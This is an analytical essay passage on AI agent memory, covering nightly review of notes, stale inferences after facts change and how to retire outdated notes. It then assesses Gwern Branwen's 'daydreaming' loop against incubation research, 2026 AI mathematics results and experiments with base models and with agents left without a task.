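The rise from 14% to 76% is weaker evidence for nightly review than it looks, because the agent without a rewrite no longer had most of the answers. It kept only the most recent turns of the day that fitted under the limit. After the tenth night it had up to 117,000 tokens from day ten, or 9% of the 1.3 million tokens in the whole history, and nothing from the nine days before. If the answers are spread evenly over the ten days, an agent that used this text perfectly would get about 9% of the questions right, so a score of 14% is about what one would expect.

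The scores from the first morning after each relevant conversation support this. Accuracy fell overnight by 26 points without a rewrite and by 8 points with a clean one, but by the end of the ten days the two agents were 62 points apart. Much of the final difference therefore built up later, as the agent without a rewrite lost one day after another.

To separate the two sources of gain, let $N$ be the score with neither notes nor old records, $R$ the score with the raw records and a search tool, and $W$ the score with reviewed notes. Then

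$$W - N = (R - N) + (W - R)$$

The first bracket is the value of having access to the past, and the second is what the review adds. In Zou's experiment $W - N$ is about 62 points, but nobody measured $R$. The experiment limited the notes to imitate human forgetting, which made some kind of condensing necessary. But a company can store 1.3 million tokens of text for almost nothing, and a model can search them.

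Anthropic's wiki tests come closer to measuring the second bracket, because the model could search the same original files with and without the wiki. $W - R$ was 8 points for the Stainless questions and 14 in the merger test, which compared the wiki with search. These gains are useful but far smaller than 62 points, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. An agent that doesn't know to look for limits on the user's time won't know to search old chats for "15 minutes", so review might add more for old chats than it does for company documents.

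The compute budgets in the wiki tests were still unequal. The model with search alone used more tokens per question, but it got none of the computation that went into the wiki. If the 128 sessions had been divided equally among the 25 questions, each would have received about five extra sessions, all of which could have gone into reading files relevant to that question. That might well have closed the gap. With 10,000 questions, each would get about a hundredth of a session, which would hardly help.

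A fair test of nightly review would give one agent its notes and another the complete raw logs, a good search tool and the same number of tokens to answer each question. Another version would also add each question's share of the overnight tokens to the second agent's budget. The database and Pokémon experiments lack this control, as does Zou's. The T²Mem study of long chats came fairly close by removing the prepared entries. This raised token use much more than it lowered accuracy, but the entries were only a light index, and a thorough review might have helped more.

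An agent can also fail to retrieve the right note when it has one stored. Lorica describes an agent framework in the Continual-ARC benchmark that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before it saw each task. Those notes included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when the agent could have used it.

### When the facts change

When an agent reviews its records, it draws conclusions that can remain in storage after the facts behind them have changed. Suppose an overnight job reads that the rent for flat 3 is 900 a month and adds a note that the tenant pays 10,800 a year. A clerk then corrects the monthly rent to 950, but the yearly figure is still wrong.

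*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of leaving such a conclusion in memory. On 462 questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 90.7% when the old conclusion remained and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the false content lowered accuracy, not the extra text. The longer the error went unnoticed, the more conclusions depended on it, and the less it helped to correct only the original fact. An agent that calculates the yearly rent from the lease when the tenant asks avoids this problem, because no background process has stored an inference that may later need repair.

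Old notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, reports a 2026 test in which the facts were reversed after the agent had stored them:

| Memory | Score after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Adds new notes and keeps the old ones | 0.210 |
| Lets the latest note win | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Retires notes that are no longer true | 0.950 |

Surprisingly, giving priority to the latest note didn't help at all. One possible reason is that the software has to recognise that two notes concern the same fact before it can replace one with the other. "Ms Ortiz pays 900" and "the rent for flat 3 is now 950" share hardly any words. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for outdated information in agents' memories, found that current systems match such notes poorly and lose tens of percentage points because of it.

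Search results below the top one also affect accuracy. *StaleBench* compared two systems that returned the same top result for every question. When the results didn't show dates, the answers based on them still differed in accuracy by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. This is probably because one system also returned conflicting versions of the fact further down, and the model couldn't tell which was current. Dating every note would be an easy precaution, and it would leave the model to resolve the contradiction when it answers.

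Overwriting notes creates a different risk. *MoM* (2026) points out that the system can't recover if the new version is wrong. The paper recommends keeping replaced notes as a record of where the current ones came from, but out of the agent's normal view. Anthropic's design allows for this, since a dreaming job leaves the old store intact and customers can restore earlier versions. Zou's agent had no such protection. It was told that the day's transcript would be gone by morning, so once a false detail was in its notes, the agent had nothing to check it against.

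The harm a wrong note does also depends on where it is stored. 机器之心 explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file and opens other notes when it needs them. An error in that opening section enters every session, while an error in another note affects only the sessions that read it. A nightly review that moves important notes to the top can therefore spread its own mistakes to every session, so those lines are the ones most worth checking against the original logs.

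## Does undirected thinking find ideas that no prompt asks for?

In the nightly reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, somebody has told the model to look for mistakes, preferences or outdated facts. Suppose that one of the property company's notes records damp in flat 7 every January, and another records that a contractor refills the heating system above it every December. Someone who read both notes might suspect a leak, but no tenant will ask about the connection, and no instruction mentions damp. In 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that language models should use a lot of computation to look for links of this kind, and suggested that they might not have important new ideas otherwise.

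### The daydreaming loop

*LLM Daydreaming* starts from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no language model had apparently made a major discovery. The models store far more knowledge than any person has, and tens of millions of people had used them seriously since late 2022.

Branwen suggests that language models lack continual learning and continual thinking. A model with fixed weights can't build on its own experience, and Branwen knows of nobody with anterograde amnesia who has produced a major novelty. People also have ideas about things they weren't thinking about, such as a clever reply that comes to mind hours too late. The idea for the essay came to Branwen during work on an unrelated piece about video games. In Branwen's experience, such thoughts stop during intense work and return during breaks.

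The proposed remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program picks two stored facts or notes at random.
2. It prompts a model to find a connection that isn't obvious, for instance an analogy, a contradiction or a problem that both have in common.
3. It prompts a critic to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. It adds the best results to the store, where they can become half of a later pair.

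The last step lets the loop build larger combinations without sampling three or more notes at once. If a link between A and B goes into the store, the program can later pair it with C. The loop misses any combination whose parts are uninteresting in pairs, but Branwen suspects these are too rare to matter.

The loop also depends on ideas being easier to judge than to produce, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to invent. Branwen worries that the search may exploit the critic's errors. A program that generates millions of ideas and keeps those with the highest scores will also keep bad ideas that the critic overrates.

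### A million notes

The number of pairs among $n$ notes is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A million notes form about 500 billion pairs. If the brainstorm and the criticism together take 1,000 tokens per pair, checking every pair once takes 500 trillion tokens. Each new note adds another million pairs.

Branwen guesses, based loosely on the human brain, that daydreaming would cost at most 20 times as much as ordinary use. The essay also suggests that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task. Either budget would cover only a sample of the pairs. Suppose the property company uses 100 million tokens a month to answer tenants. Twenty times that amount would cover two million pairs a month, and getting through every pair at that rate would take about 21,000 years.

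The company could check only pairs of notes about the same building. If its million notes cover 1,000 buildings equally, there are about 500 million such pairs, and checking them would take 21 years. The damp and the heating system would be among them. According to *A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the first version of a system for generating jokes also wasted computation, because it sampled prompts at random and many were irrelevant. The later version takes similarity into account. But Branwen is concerned that the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones, and filters like these would remove them.

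The critic's mistakes matter even more than the number of pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one pair in ten million yields a valuable idea, and that the critic accepts every valuable idea but also one worthless idea in a thousand. The company would get a valuable idea about every five months, along with some 10,000 worthless ones. Somebody would have to sort through them all, or the company would need a better test than a model's rating.

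Few customers would pay for this daydreaming, so Branwen expects AI companies to do it themselves and train smaller models on the results. Competitors often copy a model by training on its answers, but they could not easily copy ideas that they don't know to ask about.

### What a break does for people

The case for continual thinking rests mainly on human experience. Psychologists call it incubation when people do better on a problem after setting it aside. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who takes a break does better than about 61% of those who don't. The benefit was larger for tasks that require many ideas than for puzzles with a single solution, and smaller when people spent the break on something demanding. On verbal puzzles, an easy task during the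 break helped more than rest did.

So the effect is real but modest, and it has several possible causes:

- People recover from fatigue.
- They forget a wrong approach that they had been stuck on.
- They come across something that gives them a clue.
- Their brains keep working on the problem without their noticing.

Only the last of these resembles background computation. A language model doesn't get tired. While handling a single request, a program can discard a wrong approach by restarting the model with an empty context window, and can supply a clue by adding text to the prompt.

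There is some evidence for unconscious work. Gilhooly and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Wait to Incubate*, asked people to think of unusual uses for an object. Some had a break after working on the task for a while, and others had one immediately after hearing the instructions. The immediate break helped more. The people who took it hadn't yet tried a wrong approach, so they had nothing to forget. The researchers also looked for signs that people had deliberately thought about the task during the break, and found none.

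The evidence for mind wandering is weaker. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird and colleagues, 2012) reported that an easy task, which lets the mind wander, improved people's later ideas. Murray and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat this in two studies and found no evidence that mind wandering during a break makes people more creative.

The best-known experiment on sleep is *Sleep Inspires Insight* by Wagner and colleagues (2004). People transformed strings of digits step by step, unaware that a hidden rule gave the final answer after the second step. After a night's sleep, 59% discovered the rule, compared with 23% of people who stayed awake for as long. Each group had only 22 people. Sleep made no difference to people who hadn't practised the task beforehand, so it seems to have helped by processing material from a problem people had already worked on.

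Later studies disagree about which kind of sleep matters. In *Sleep Onset Is a Creative Sweet Spot* (2021), Lacaux and colleagues gave people a 20-minute break from the same digit task. Löwe and colleagues (2025) used a similar break with a different task, in which people had to notice that the colour of some moving dots had become informative. These are the shares who had the insight:

| Study | Stayed awake | Reached only the lightest sleep | Reached the next stage |
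|---|---|---|---|
| Lacaux and colleagues | 30% | 83% | 14% |
| Löwe and colleagues | 56% | 64% | 86% |

In both studies, people fell asleep or stayed awake on their own, so those who slept may have differed in other ways. In *Incubation, Not Sleep, Aids Problem-Solving*, Brodt and colleagues (2018) found that a break helped people solve problems whether or not they slept.

Researchers have also studied brain activity during rest. In *Offline Replay Supports Planning in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Momennejad and colleagues had 24 people learn which sequences of choices led to rewards, then changed the rewards at the end of some sequences. To choose well at the start, people had to combine the new rewards with what they knew about the earlier steps. Brain scans during rest periods showed activity associated with those earlier steps, and people with more of it changed their plans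 more successfully. This is a correlation in a small group, and the task is closer to revising a known plan when rewards change than to having an unexpected idea.

Branwen suggests that daydreaming involves the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when people rest than when they concentrate on an outside task. But people at rest also remember, plan and think about each other, so this activity doesn't show that the brain is testing random pairs of facts. Bartoli and colleagues (2024) electrically stimulated parts of the network in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and the patients' ideas for using everyday objects became less original. The network therefore seems to contribute to original thought, but the patients in this experiment were working on a question that somebody had asked them.

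Another attempt to take a design from the sleeping brain uses Erik Hoel's idea that dreams prevent overfitting. Zou tested the idea on an agent's notes and found no benefit.

### Discoveries that began with a question

Patel's question assumed that models had made no major discoveries, which stopped being true in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The daydreaming loop is meant to find this kind of link between distant fields, but the model found it while working on a question that had already been posed.

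In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. The whole field already knew that this was the question to answer. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as they had known each other, and three other researchers hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

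OpenAI chose the questions in advance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, which means the model produced results on about 9% of them. Each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, in a statement included in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). It published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. In Scientific American's coverage of an earlier proof, for which OpenAI did release the prompt, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most of that prompt served to make the model put in enough effort.

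People sometimes supply the method as well. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, used an approach called forcing. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed this approach.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved the most human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The hypothesis says that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

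Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and found the right setting to try it in. Claude then moved far ahead. It suggested, among other things, repeating a certain construction about $\sqrt{X}$ times when dealing with primes up to size $X$, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises Alpöge's part and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone.

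This is how the work was divided in some of these cases:

| Result in 2026 | Where the question came from | Where the approach came from |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's distance conjecture, May | Erdős, 1946 | the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September | a famous open problem | two mathematicians' earlier work |
| Unique Games Conjecture, October | Subhash Khot, and OpenAI's list | apparently the model |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude |

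Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July also began with a suggestion. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for proposing the problem.

None of these accounts mentions a background process that combines random facts. A model that starts from a prompt can therefore make major discoveries, so continual thinking can't be a general requirement for them. The evidence is weaker on continual learning, because the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training, and Alpöge could remember what had worked in earlier sessions and use it to guide Claude.

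But answering a question is different from choosing one. The Unique Games Conjecture influenced computer science for more than twenty years before anyone could prove it, because Khot had found a statement on which many other results depended. Mathematics already has many such questions, and a proof checker can check the answers. The 372 results show what a model can do with existing questions, but they give little evidence about whether it could have come up with the Unique Games Conjecture.

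### A result that nobody requested

One discovery falls between the two. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic but isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

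Claude didn't prove the hypothesis in this attempt, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the important zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. It did this by combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The prompt didn't mention this smaller problem or either line of research, so the result resembles an idea found by the daydreaming loop. But the hypothesis guided the search by determining which facts were relevant and giving the model a way to recognise progress.

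Thirty of the copies tried to find new ideas and failed, while two developed the main ideas and 13 contributed to them. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, far more than fits in one context window, so this was a long search that someone requested, not a single chain of thought.

### Where models still reuse old ideas

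Results outside mathematics have been less impressive. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models had to invent a training method that matched one people had recently found. The models hadn't seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

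In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* evaluated newer models on tasks from Epoch's own research. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to tell which of their findings were important. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which would be a serious problem for a daydreaming loop in which a model criticises its own ideas.

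These findings fit Branwen's description better than the mathematical results do, but they don't point specifically to a lack of background thought. A model that sticks with its first attempt is using its time badly, and a program could require it to try ten approaches before choosing one. Claude's 650 failed ideas on the Riemann hypothesis show that a model can be made to try many more. The difference between the findings and the mathematical results may also come from the quality of the feedback, since the training methods took experiments to evaluate, while a proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation.

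### Taking a daydreaming system apart

Engineers have built systems that resemble the proposal. *ReMIND* (2026) describes one in which one module produces unusual combinations and another checks that they make sense and extracts the new ideas, which the system then develops further. The paper compares this system with ordinary prompting, using different prompts, lengths, random seeds and degrees of randomness. The system produced ideas that were both new and coherent, but only in some runs. Such a system would therefore need either many attempts or a reliable way to pick out the good ideas.

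In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested which parts of such a system matter. The study used base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. Each run began with one sentence, such as a remark about a town with two clocks. The model then had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens with no task and no way to stop, so after the first sentence it was mostly continuing its own output.

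By itself, the model soon got stuck. It might repeat "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens or write an answer key for an English exam. In the original remedy, a monitor looked for interesting moments, a judge reviewed them, and the software sometimes cleared most of the context and began a new subject. Ono Filho then tried much simpler versions. One only made recently used words less likely. Others also inserted text every 300 tokens to change the subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name."

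Claude Opus 5 scored short stretches of the text from 0 to 10. It judged how surprising they were, whether they made a sensible connection between distant things, and whether they were coherent. These are the averages over ten opening sentences:

| Version | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left alone | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Less repetition | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Less repetition, with paragraph breaks | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.50 |
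| Less repetition, with "And so, as before," | 1.08 | 0.89 | 3.45 |
| Less repetition, with new subjects | 2.90 | 2.40 | 6.40 |
| The same, but clearing the earlier text | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |
| Original system with monitor and judge | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

Introducing the new subject accounted for most of the effect. Adding a paragraph break or restoring the opening sentence had no measurable effect. The monitor timed interruptions no better than a clock did. The judge approved none of the 80 moments it reviewed, so it never affected the text.

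A new clue and forgetting, two of the explanations for human incubation, both helped the model. Clearing the earlier text raised all three scores, partly because the model could no longer copy it. Nothing ran in the background between the interruptions, so the experiment produced more surprising text without anything like unconscious work.

Repetition may have inflated these gains. The software cycled through the same four sentences, and the model often answered a repeated sentence by copying its previous answer. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it could score a copied passage as a surprising connection. When Ono Filho counted only new text, the changes of subject still raised surprise by 1.25 points and connection by 0.71 compared with less repetition alone. The texts also weren't coherent as complete documents and read like a series of fresh starts.

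In a further test with an objective measure, the model had to invent rules for packing items into as few containers as possible when they arrive one at a time. With interruptions, it produced three to four times as many different rules that worked, but the best rule was no better than without them. This is a problem for the daydreaming loop, which depends on rare outstanding ideas and so benefits from variety only if it sometimes improves the best result. However, the models were small and had not been trained for such work, so a stronger model might make better use of the variety.

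### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, let six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, choose what to think about instead of giving them a random pair of notes. The study ran each model three times. In each run, a program called the model ten times, and each time the model received its earlier output. It could read and write stored notes and message a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

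The behaviour fell into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 worked on projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns.

In one project, o3 produced what looks like the kind of idea Branwen hopes for. It started with algorithms modelled on ants, which mark good routes with a scent. It then proposed a second scent to mark bad routes, and connected this with the penalties used in reinforcement learning. Over the following calls it worked out the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea and found four errors in its own code. But it couldn't run the program, and the study didn't examine whether the idea was new or useful.

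These agents were prompted too. Every cycle began with a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose actively what to explore. An agent told that it was on standby might have behaved quite differently. The operator's replies also influenced some of the runs. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to the models' training.

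The consistency counts against the idea that a model left alone will explore many subjects. The settings probably contributed to it, because most of the models ran with very little randomness in their choice of words. Even so, a model that turns to philosophy in all three of its runs has a strong tendency to do so, and running it for longer wouldn't necessarily change that. The random selection in Branwen's loop would at least force it to consider other subjects.

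### One prompt for everything

An obvious reply to Branwen is that daydreaming needs only one prompt, such as "find something interesting in these notes". The loop already consists of ordinary prompts, and a few lines of code can choose the random pairs, so the property company could run it at any time of day.

The reply also answers part of Branwen's point that nobody knows which ideas to ask for, because a user can ask for unexpected links in general without mentioning damp. But a general request doesn't specify how many pairs to try, which ones, or how to recognise a good result. A user who sends the prompt once gets one sample, probably from the subjects the model already tends to produce. With the invented rates above, finding one valuable idea would take ten million samples on average, and no user would wait for that.

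The remaining part of the claim is about who pays for the search. A tenant who asks a question values the answer, but a search through unrelated notes has no customer until it finds something. A company has to set aside the computation in advance and accept that most of it will be wasted.

Random pairs may not be the best use of that budget. The 31 million tokens that Claude used on the Riemann hypothesis would cover only 31,000 of the 500 billion pairs, at 1,000 tokens each. Claude's work on that hard problem produced a valuable result that nobody had requested. Anthropic chose to publish this success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. But it suggests that a company hoping for unexpected ideas could give its idle machines a difficult question, such as why its buildings use so much heating, and keep whatever else they find while working on it.
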